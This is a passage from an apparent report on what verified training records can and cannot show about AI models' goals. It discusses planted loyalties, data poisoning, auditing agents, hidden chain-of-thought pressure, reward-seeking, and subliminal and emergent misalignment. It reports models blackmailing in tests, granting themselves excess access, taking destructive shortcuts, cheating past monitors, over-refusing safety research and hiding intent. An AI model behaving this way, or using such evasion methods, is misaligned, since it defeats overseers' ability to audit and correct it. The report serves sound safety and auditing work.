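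In its first statement, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its public release. It added that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the company told the New York Times a day later that it was "impossible" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months had influenced the system, including through training.

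The second statement covers the Euler result of 15 August but doesn't mention prompts from before early July or Alpöge's own use of OpenAI's products. A fixed cut-off date for user data could explain why OpenAI was so sure about the recent prompts, but an outsider can't check that explanation.

Several kinds of evidence in the dispute can't settle where the idea came from. The computer-checked proof shows only that the mathematics is right. OpenAI offered to show the pair its prompts, which would reveal what the staff told the agents but not what the model had learned beforehand. A log of who opened customers' files wouldn't reveal that either, because an automated pipeline can collect training data without anyone reading the files.

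Comparing the proofs doesn't help much either. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Euler solution used a very different method from the pair's, while its Navier–Stokes solution used a similar one. But the approach came from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have reached a similar proof from the published papers. A different method also doesn't rule out that they drew on a private draft.

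The commentary *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI may train on personal Codex sessions unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default. Live Science could not establish which type of account Buckmaster had. Even a business contract would show only what OpenAI had promised, so an auditor would still need to see what the pipeline did.

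To rule out influence through training, the auditor would need:

- both mathematicians' sessions, with the accounts' consent settings on each date
- a log of all user data that entered OpenAI's training collections, with a link from each session to any edited, summarised or de-identified version
- batch records for every version of the model that the agents used
- the same records for the models it started from, and for those that wrote or graded its training data

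The link between sessions and de-identified versions may be the hardest to supply, because de-identification removes the information that would connect a text to its author. A developer could keep the link in a table of hashes that only an auditor may open. Without this table, the auditor would have to search for the drafts by content, which is difficult if the text has been paraphrased.

The batch records would have to cover several versions of the model. OpenAI had been training it since 28 August and switched the agents to a newer version during the effort. The model was already so strong after a few days of training that it had almost certainly started from earlier weights, so a log that began on 28 August would miss most of its history. OpenAI's announcement does not mention any commitments made during the run. If the company compiled the records only after the dispute began, the auditor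 would have to replay some of the training steps to check whether the records were genuine.

Complete records that contained nothing from either account would settle the training question in OpenAI's favour. If the records contained the drafts, Buckmaster could prove that the drafts were used in training, but not that they influenced the agents' work. Testing for influence would mean retraining the model without the drafts and giving the agents the problem again. OpenAI representatives estimated that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. A fair test would need several attempts, because a single failure could be bad luck.

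Training records also can't show what the agents read while they worked or what OpenAI's staff knew. Checking what the agents read would require the stored web pages, the tool logs and the 2.7 million messages that the agents sent while solving the problem. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour prompted its effort, and the hint that a famous problem had become solvable may itself have helped its staff.

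## What a verified record can establish about alignment

A complete record could settle whether OpenAI trained on two mathematicians' drafts. A regulator is more likely to ask whether a model has goals that its developer didn't intend or hasn't disclosed, and no log has an entry for that. The reasoning from a record to a model's goals takes three steps:

1. The record, once checked, proves a process claim. For example, the developer did no further training after the safety tests.
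2. The process claim bears on a hypothesis about the model, such as that someone secretly trained it to favour a particular company.
3. The verifier becomes less confident in that hypothesis.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. With H for the hypothesis,

odds of H after the check = odds of H before × P(pass | H) / P(pass | not H)

where P(pass | H) is the probability that the record passes if H is true. If the record would pass a tenth as often when H is true, the odds fall tenfold. If it would pass just as often, the check tells the verifier nothing about H, however good the cryptography.

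Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists five ways training could produce a misaligned model. Two should leave signs in the data from later training stages. Training may encourage the bad behaviour directly, including through deliberate data tampering, or it may encourage a milder fault that spreads into something worse. The other three may leave no signs in that data. A habit from pretraining may survive, examples that each look harmless may together teach bad behaviour, or the model may reason deceptively while producing innocent-looking work.

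Four process claims matter most:

| Process claim | Record needed | Hypothesis it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| No undeclared training took place between the audited checkpoint and release | Linked hashes of the model before and after every stage, and proof of which weights are in use | Someone planted a hidden objective after the audit |
| Test material stayed out of training | Searchable data logs, and a dated log of test results and the changes that followed | The model passed because it had learned the tests |
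| Rewards didn't depend on the model's private reasoning | The exact inputs and outputs of the reward code | Training taught the model to keep its intentions out of its reasoning |
| The developer used the specification and reward code it declared | Hashes of the specification, reward code and grading models, tied to the steps that used them | The developer trained for something other than what it published |

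Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT can't prove any of these, because it certifies a test score.

### No undeclared training before release

A planted loyalty is a hidden tendency to serve a particular person, company or government, which someone has trained into a model that otherwise behaves normally. Planting hidden behaviour can take very little computing power. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours so that others could practise finding them. They used 6,000 conversations to train the behaviour into some of the 70-billion-parameter models. If each conversation was 2,000 tokens long, the training took about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the 6ND formula. Meta's cluster in the earlier example could do that in less than a second, so no compute account would reveal it.

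The claim therefore depends on the chain of hashes described earlier, which would break if the developer left out a stage between the audited model and the one customers use.

An unbroken record starting from the audited model doesn't help if someone planted the loyalty before the audit. In that case, the record has to cover every stage back to the random starting weights, and someone has to search the declared data for the planted material. Anthropic admits it can't definitively rule out data poisoning in its own models.

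### Looking for a planted objective in the data

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game in which one team trains a model to have an objective and keep it secret, and other teams with different levels of access try to identify it. The game tests auditing methods against a known answer, but people can play it only once with each model.

Anthropic later built AI agents that could play this game repeatedly. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. To succeed, the agents needed to search the training data by meaning and to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents,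 so they may succeed less often on other models.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured the value of data access more directly. They gave an agent eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, and it audited each of them 20 times with each set of tools. The malicious datasets contained no single example that an ordinary content filter would stop. The researchers then set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of the harmless audits raised a false alarm:

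| What the agent could use | Malicious audits caught |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The data helped because auditors could use them to guess which prompts would bring out the hidden behaviour. But with only 100 harmless audits, a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm, and the results depend heavily on the threshold. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, they caught 18.1% using the data alone and only 6.2% using the full set of tools.

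In these experiments, the agent was guaranteed to have the real dataset. An outside auditor has to take the developer's word for that unless a verified record ties the data to the weights.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that behavioural audits never detected a planted loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured. However, a monitor that read samples of the training data flagged planted examples.

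The training method also affects how much confidence a clean audit justifies. In the *AuditBench* tests, an agent with ordinary chat access included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 35.5% of the time, and the best extra tool raised this to 58%. With that tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if they had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A verified record of how the developer trained a model can therefore help an auditor judge what a failure to find anything means.

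Behavioural audits can succeed without the data when a model makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work but not to avoid detection. Using about 2,100 test conversations from an automated agent, the auditor identified all five correctly within the two hours allowed. The agent's report and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two was hard to find among thousands of conversations.

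### How far a passed check changes belief

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 2% chance that someone planted an objective in a model, and a 5% chance that a harmful objective arose by itself during training. (All the numbers in this example are invented, and the model can't have both faults.) The verifier then checks the claim that there was no undeclared training. An honest record passes 95% of the time, since files go missing and hardware fails. If someone did plant an objective, they used one of three methods:

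| Method | Share of cases | Chance that the record passes |
|---|---|---|
| An undeclared training stage | 60% | 5% |
| Undeclared examples within a declared stage | 20% | 90% |
| Examples in the declared data | 20% | 95% |

The 90% reflects how easily random checks miss small changes, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge.

The record of a model with a planted objective passes with a probability of

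0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.40

If the record does pass, the chance of a planted objective falls from 2% to

(0.02 × 0.40) / (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.9%

An objective that arose by itself doesn't make the record any less accurate, so that record passes 95% of the time, just like the record of a sound model. Its chance becomes

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 5.1%

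It rises slightly because a competing possibility has become less likely.

More thorough checks would widen the difference. If the verifier could check every step, so that undeclared examples also passed only 5% of the time, the chance of a planted objective would fall to 0.5%. If auditors then found nothing in a search of the declared data that would expose planted examples half the time, that chance would fall to 0.3%. The chance of an objective that arose by itself would stay at 5.1% in both cases.

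The result depends heavily on the shares in the table. Someone who knew about the checks would avoid an undeclared stage. If everyone who planted an objective did so through the declared data, a passed check would leave the chance of a planted objective at 2%, and the auditors would have to rely on reading the data and testing the model.

### Tests the model did not train on

Evidence about an objective that arose by itself has to come mostly from the model's behaviour and reasoning. Process claims can make that evidence more reliable. For example, a process claim could show that the developer did not train the model on an alignment test. Such training may teach a model to pass the test without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

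Verifying that a test stayed out of training makes a pass much more informative. Suppose the chance of a harmful objective is 5%, as in the example, and a sound model passes a certain test 95% of the time. A model with a harmful objective passes 40% of the time if the test is new to it and 90% if it trained on the test. A pass then lowers the chance of a harmful objective from 5% to 2.2% if the test is new, but only to 4.7% if the model trained on it.

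The data logs can support a claim that alignment tests were excluded from training, subject to the difficulties with paraphrases and synthetic data described earlier. Anthropic filters out public alignment tests by searching for canary strings, which are markers that the tests' makers put in the files for this purpose. It also says that it didn't build close copies of its alignment tests for training.

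A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on it. If engineers keep adjusting the training until the score improves, the model may do well only on that test. Anthropic tries to prevent this by keeping three sets of material separate. It does not use its audits and monitoring to develop fixes. When they reveal a problem, staff build a simple test that reproduces it and use that test to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix come from a third source.

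During early use of Mythos Preview within Anthropic, the model sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or took destructive shortcuts, so the company added new reinforcement learning tasks that penalised such behaviour. Anthropic says it developed these tasks without repeatedly checking them against its evaluations. To confirm this, a verifier would need the training data and a dated log of every evaluation result and every change to the training. The verifier would also have to judge whether the new tasks resembled the evaluations too closely.

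The record is useful even if the auditor writes new tests after the developer has committed to the weights, because the model may have trained on similar older tests.

### Rewards that ignored the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. But if the reward in reinforcement learning depends on the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a higher reward. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that training the reasoning directly does not remove all misbehaviour and can cause a model to hide its intent.

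Both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that they broke this rule by accident. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, an error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning. The affected tasks were graphical interface use, office work and some science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a separate error had exposed under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, and that Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made its priorities clear.

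OpenAI found its own cases after building a system to detect the problem and scanning past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the company's argument that this did little harm. OpenAI had shown that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores. A measure of how well overseers could monitor the models had also stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, the company repeated the training and found no effect on that measure.

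The reviewer wrote that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused, and put the chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning misaligned goals or other worrying things at perhaps 3%. If a model mentioned such a goal in one in a thousand of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down each time, the model might learn to leave the goal out, and a general measure of monitorability might not change. To judge whether this was plausible, an outsider would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which the company treats as a trade secret. A confidential training record could give a verifier that figure.

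The record would also make such errors easy to find. If a verifier draws 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received, the chance that at least one contains private reasoning is over 99.9% when 8% of all examples are affected, 78% when 1.5% are, and 1% when 0.01% are. The verifier should therefore sample every type of task and draw extra samples from the end of training, where a small error may matter more. Redwood Research estimates that a few hours' work would have revealed the error that affected 8% of examples in the earlier Claude models.

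It also suggests a test that software could run on a large scale. The software would change only the reasoning in a recorded attempt, rerun the reward code and check whether the score changes. The verifier needs the recorded attempts and the reward code, but doesn't have to repeat any training. Attestation alone would not have caught Anthropic's error, because the faulty code was the code the company meant to run, so its hash would have matched.

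A clean result removes only one reason to distrust a model's reasoning. Training that rewards only the final answers can also change how a model reasons. Developers often train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on a habit of leaving things out. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, in a chain going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The process claim would therefore have to cover every model in that chain.

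### The declared specification and reward code

Some developers publish a specification of how their models should behave, such as the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. An outsider might suspect that the training rewarded something else, such as answers that favoured the company's products. To rule this out, the record would need hashes of the specification, the reward code, and any grading model and its instructions, all tied to the training steps that used them. The verifier could then recalculate a random sample of the scores.

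A verified record would make it harder for a developer to train secretly for a different aim, but it would not show that the declared code rewarded the right things. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for tasks that a model could cheat on. It found and fixed many problems but missed others. A separate search for tasks that might reward seeking power found nothing worrying. Outsiders now have to rely on the company's summary of these searches. A verifier with access to the tasks and the reward code could repeat the searches.

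Anthropic also tested the system that monitors reinforcement learning for cheating. A key part of the system detected about 90% of the tested types of cheating often enough to raise a severe alarm. One type it didn't reliably detect was stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. In a harder test, Mythos Preview rewrote examples of cheating over up to ten rounds and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the types of cheating in this test then fell below the alarm threshold.

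The company considers the harder test unrealistic because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. This is another claim about the training process that the record could confirm. If the monitor's scores had affected the reward, even by accident, the harder test would be more relevant.

### Tracing a fault to its source

A record remains useful after the model is released. Suppose customers discover that a model adds security flaws to one company's software. Investigators could test the saved checkpoints to find out when the behaviour first appeared. If the behaviour persisted once it appeared, they could use the same halving search that finds the first mismatch in a disputed run. They could then examine the data and rewards from that stretch of training.

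To confirm the suspected cause of a fault, investigators would retrain from the last good checkpoint without the suspect material. If the fault didn't return, they would have strong evidence about where it came from. Retraining is affordable for a short round of fine-tuning but could be very expensive for pretraining.

Anthropic did a similar investigation when its models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. It traced the refusals to an imbalance between training datasets, which made the models react to certain features of a prompt's style. It tested whether those features caused the refusals and then corrected the imbalance, without training on AI safety research itself. Another fault, which took several months to fix, was that Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. Anthropic believes they learned this in pretraining and that later training didn't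 suppress it enough.

Once investigators know the cause, the record can help them find other affected models by showing which earlier runs used the same reward code and which models were trained on the faulty model's output. As in the Navier–Stokes dispute, the record is much more convincing if the developer committed to it beforehand.

Some faults have no obvious source in the data. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview's risky shortcuts came mainly from accidental generalisation, which it wouldn't expect to see directly in the training data. A verified record could help investigators rule out planted examples, but to look for the cause they would have to change parts of the training and compare the resulting models.

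## Why a verified record does not settle what a model's goals are

Suppose the record is true and complete, from the random starting weights to the released model, and all four process claims hold. A verifier with full access to it still couldn't say what the model's goals are, meaning what it would try to bring about in situations that training didn't cover.

A complete record includes the finished weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. But nobody has an accepted theory for using a run's data and updates to predict what the resulting model will pursue.

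### One reward, several goals

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in which a video-game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A full record of that training would contain the layout of every level, every move and the reward code, which refers only to the coin. An agent that wanted the coin could have made the same moves and earned the same rewards, so by Bayes' rule the record favours neither goal over the other.

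A careful reader might notice that the coin never moved. That observation alone wouldn't reveal which goal the agent had learned, but it would suggest testing the agent with the coin somewhere else. A language model's training data contain a vast number of such regularities, and nobody has a list of them.

Nearly all reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that the grader scores highly. The model can therefore learn to do what its developer intended, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking.

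Reward-seeking differs from reward-hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing code that only passes the tests. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the task properly. If the model doesn't write that reasoning down, or the record doesn't include it, the record of this model looks the same as that of a model that never thought of cheating. More varied training may not distinguish the two models either, because a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants also gets full marks.

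Reward-seeking is only one candidate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several neighbouring motivations are at least comparably plausible, and that they carry different risks.

Training runs on the same data can also produce different models. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, after each answer. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. The request for a rating had two wordings, each used in half the runs. Some of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, one sounded like a Party loyalist, and one took on the identity of the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model that rewards itself may magnify chance differences that a fixed grader would correct. With the random seeds and exactly repeatable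 software, a verifier could replay any of these runs and get the same character again, but could not have predicted that character from the prompts.

### The o3 experiment

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They didn't put the belief in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise it as a test. Instead they fine-tuned the model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated the belief as a fact. It works like this:

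1. Make two copies of the model and choose a harmless feature of programming style, f, such as single quotation marks instead of double ones.
2. Fine-tune the first copy on documents in which the grader prefers f and another authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite.
3. Fine-tune the second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and measure how often each one uses f.

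The result is

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

where R is the share of answers that use f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The second authority is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, but the method still identified the right authority for the other two versions.

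They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gap changed much less for pairs that did not include the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

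Another experiment replaced programming style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it couldn't complete the task without it. The researchers measured how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Belief: grader rewards finishing the task | Belief: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

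The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents, so the main change was that the checkpoint became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A verifier who saw only the 9% might have concluded that the checkpoint kept its promises.

Counting how often the model mentioned its grader would not have revealed the change, because the two checkpoints mentioned it at similar rates, in 30–32% of transcripts, in the researchers' tests for reward-seeking. The saved checkpoints were the useful part of the record, because the test needs copies of the model that someone can fine-tune. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), recommends auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training.

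The o3 result covers a single run, mostly on coding tasks, and may not apply to the version of o3 that OpenAI released after further training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3, using checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and found no such effect. The two runs differed in too many ways for this to refute the o3 finding. But the Olmo result means that a verifier can't infer reward-seeking from a log entry recording that the developer used this kind of training.

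### Predicting traits from training conditions

Some researchers are trying to work out which conditions make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the factor by which training makes that answer more or less likely, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the answers that training favours tend to show the trait.

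Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a question, two right and two wrong. Both right answers and one of the wrong ones sound confident, so the model sounds confident 75% of the time. An update multiplies the probability of each right answer by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.8. The model now sounds confident (1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8) / 4 = 80% of the time. The covariance between the multiplier and confidence is 0.05, and the mean multiplier w̄ is 1, which gives the same increase of five percentage points. The reward code checks only whether the answer is right, so an auditor who read every line of it would find nothing about confidence.

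A simulation in the paper shows the same effect with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer, even though the reward function never changed and did not include the traits. The researchers also applied the equation to small language models.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

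If a run has 1,000 episodes in ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment has about 100 chances to earn a reward. With 1,000 environments it has one chance, while reward-seeking, or trying to please the grader, can earn a reward in all of them. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very unlikely at the start, provided the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

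A verified record could supply the inputs for such predictions, including the number of environments, the model's attempts and the rewards. But someone also has to score each attempt for the trait. Scoring is easy for programming style and fairly easy for confidence. It is much harder for a motive, because a correct answer looks the same whether the model was trying to help the user or to please the grader.

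### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject sometimes changes its behaviour well beyond that subject. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code, could become broadly misaligned, which they called emergent misalignment. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found the same effect in several model families, sizes and training settings. In a related experiment, models that learned outdated bird names from a 19th-century book sometimes behaved as if they were living in that century.

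An auditor who found insecure code in a training record would expect the model to write insecure code, and might not think to test its views on unrelated subjects. A list of old bird names would probably raise no concern.

The spread is partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activity on test questions before the narrow fine-tuning to predict, with some success, how well aligned the answers to those questions would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned overall.

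*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spreads more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. By that rule, a model that learned to give bad medical advice would be more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad summaries of medical papers. An auditor could use such findings to choose tests, but they don't identify the model's goals.

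### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported an even stranger effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues describe the experiment, which they repeated with variations:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love a certain animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
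4. A "student", normally a copy of the same model without the instruction, learns from the remaining lists. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 of them.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student model often picks the same animal as the teacher, although its training data never mention animals. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the two models' shared starting weights, which cause the student's updates to move it in a similar direction to the teacher.

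A model with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, shows how this could happen. Its liking for cats is a, and its answer to a number prompt is a + b. The teacher's a goes up to 1, so its answer to the number prompt becomes 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and learns to give the same answer. Both weights affect that answer equally, so training raises each to 0.5, and the student ends up with half the teacher's liking for cats. In a model with a different starting point, the answer to the number prompt might depend on weights that have nothing to do with cats.

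Several experiments support this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals with an Olmo teacher and a Qwen student, then swapped the models' roles, and found no transfer in either direction. The Qwen student chose dogs 10.1% of the time before learning from an Olmo teacher that favored dogs, and 5.2% afterward. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters by learning from unrelated answers written by a teacher trained to count them. A student built on a different base model, Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as the 9.3% of a comparison student whose teacher had no letter-counting training.

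But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. It used base models, which have had only pretraining, whereas the earlier tests mostly used chat models. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) also discusses transfer between model families. Other researchers have linked this kind of transfer to traces of meaning in the text. A verifier therefore shouldn't assume that data from another company's model are safe.

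Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. Before fine-tuning, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After learning from a wolf-loving teacher, it did so up to 50% of the time if the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only about 13% with no system prompt. When the prompt in both training and testing said the model was ChatGPT, the figure reached 98%. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA add-on and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. That makes it less worrying for large runs that update every weight. The same method of making data can therefore have almost no effect or a huge one, depending on settings that few readers of a record would examine closely.

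Ordinary text can carry traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), a student learned from a teacher's faithful paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference. Checking that each paraphrase matched its original didn't prevent this. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found that misalignment can pass from teacher to student even when the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores it. A search of the training text would then find only the student's own words.

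### Reading trillions of tokens

People couldn't read the whole record even if they knew what to look for. At 250 words a minute, someone who read for 2,000 hours a year would get through about 40 million tokens. The 15.6 trillion tokens in the Llama 3.1 405B example would take 390,000 years of work.

Reading a random sample would show what most of the training data are like, but rare documents can also affect a model's behaviour. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed stayed nearly constant, although the larger models trained on far more data. If the Llama collection of roughly 15.6 billion documents contained 250 such documents, a random sample of a million, which would take one person about 25 years to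 read, would have only a 1.6% chance of including any of them.

AI models can read much faster than people. By the 2N rule for running a model, one with 8 billion parameters could read all 15.6 trillion tokens using about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.7% of the compute used for the training run. It could find many documents with openly harmful content, but it would also need to recognise a list of numbers or a faithful paraphrase that passes on a trait.

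Researchers have started to develop tools for finding hidden traits in training data. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* describes a method that looks for hidden biases using only the text. The words it finds seem to depend on which model generated the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to discover and prevent the transfer of a trait without knowing in advance what the trait is. Neither method can yet give a verifier a full list of what a large dataset teaches a model.

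### An honest developer with a misaligned model

The checks in a verification scheme mainly protect against a developer that lies, but an honest developer can still have a misaligned model. Suppose a company's current model slightly prefers plans that give AI systems more freedom from supervision, and nobody has noticed. The staff use it to write training code for the next model, filter web pages, produce worked solutions and grade the new model's attempts. AI already writes most of the code at the leading developers.

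Suppose a company uses an old model to filter training data and grade answers for a new one, and records all of this truthfully. Every hash matches, and replay produces the right weights. Attestation confirms that the approved code ran, but it doesn't show what the new model will learn from the choices made during training. The old model may have set a filter a little too loosely or given slightly higher marks to certain borderline answers, and a reviewer could find each decision reasonable. This can happen without the old model planning it, because its preferences can affect its choices, as a person's can.

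The solutions it wrote could also pass on the preference directly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* gives the example of a politically biased model that writes code or mathematical reasoning for its successors. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions even after researchers had removed every case of the teacher acting on them. In other experiments, a student model learned to favour something despite filters set up to detect that specific attitude.

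A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how inheritance could add to the risk. Say a harmful disposition arises by itself in 5% of new models, and a model that has one passes it to its successor half the time. The chance that generation n + 1 has the disposition is then

x(n+1) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × x(n)

This gives 5% for the first generation, 7.4% for the second and 8.5% for the third, and the figure levels off at about 9.5% in later generations. A fully accurate record would pass verification in every generation, whether or not the model had the disposition.

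If the company uses the old model to search the record for problems, the same preference could affect what that model reports. A model from an unrelated family would be a better choice, but it could still miss the problem.

### How far records can help

Defenders of training records can reply that the records narrow the search for bad dispositions. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* suggests that tracking where data came from, and testing the model that wrote it, may still work when inspecting the content fails. A good record shows which earlier models wrote, filtered or graded the data, so an auditor knows which ones to test. In the invented example, tests that always caught a bad teacher would bring the risk back down from 9.5% to 5%. The remaining 5% comes from dispositions the model didn't inherit from a teacher, which a record of earlier models doesn't help to find. Real tests would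 also miss some bad teachers.

With enough records, researchers could also compare training conditions with how models turned out, which would supply data for a science of training. The Olmo test is a small example. It used checkpoints that anyone can download, and vigji, who did it as part of a course, published the code and results. Such experiments don't necessarily need much compute. The 144 copies of o3 for the tests of programming style were fine-tuned on about 20 million tokens each, or around 2.9 billion in total, which is less than 0.02% of the number used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

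But two companies' training runs differ in hundreds of ways, so comparing their records can't easily show which difference mattered. To find out, researchers would have to repeat a run with one thing changed, and Zhong's results suggest they might need several seeds for each version. This is affordable for small models, but nobody will repeat a $100 million run dozens of times, and findings from small models may not carry over to large ones.

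To learn how training conditions shape goals, researchers also need to know what goals the models in their data ended up with. The o3 test measures only one tendency on one kind of task. Researchers do know the objective of a model that was deliberately trained to have one, such as the model in the auditing game by Marks and colleagues. But a goal that arises by itself may leave different signs, so a method that detects deliberately trained objectives could still fail on the models that regulators most want to understand.

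## What still depends on the developer's cooperation

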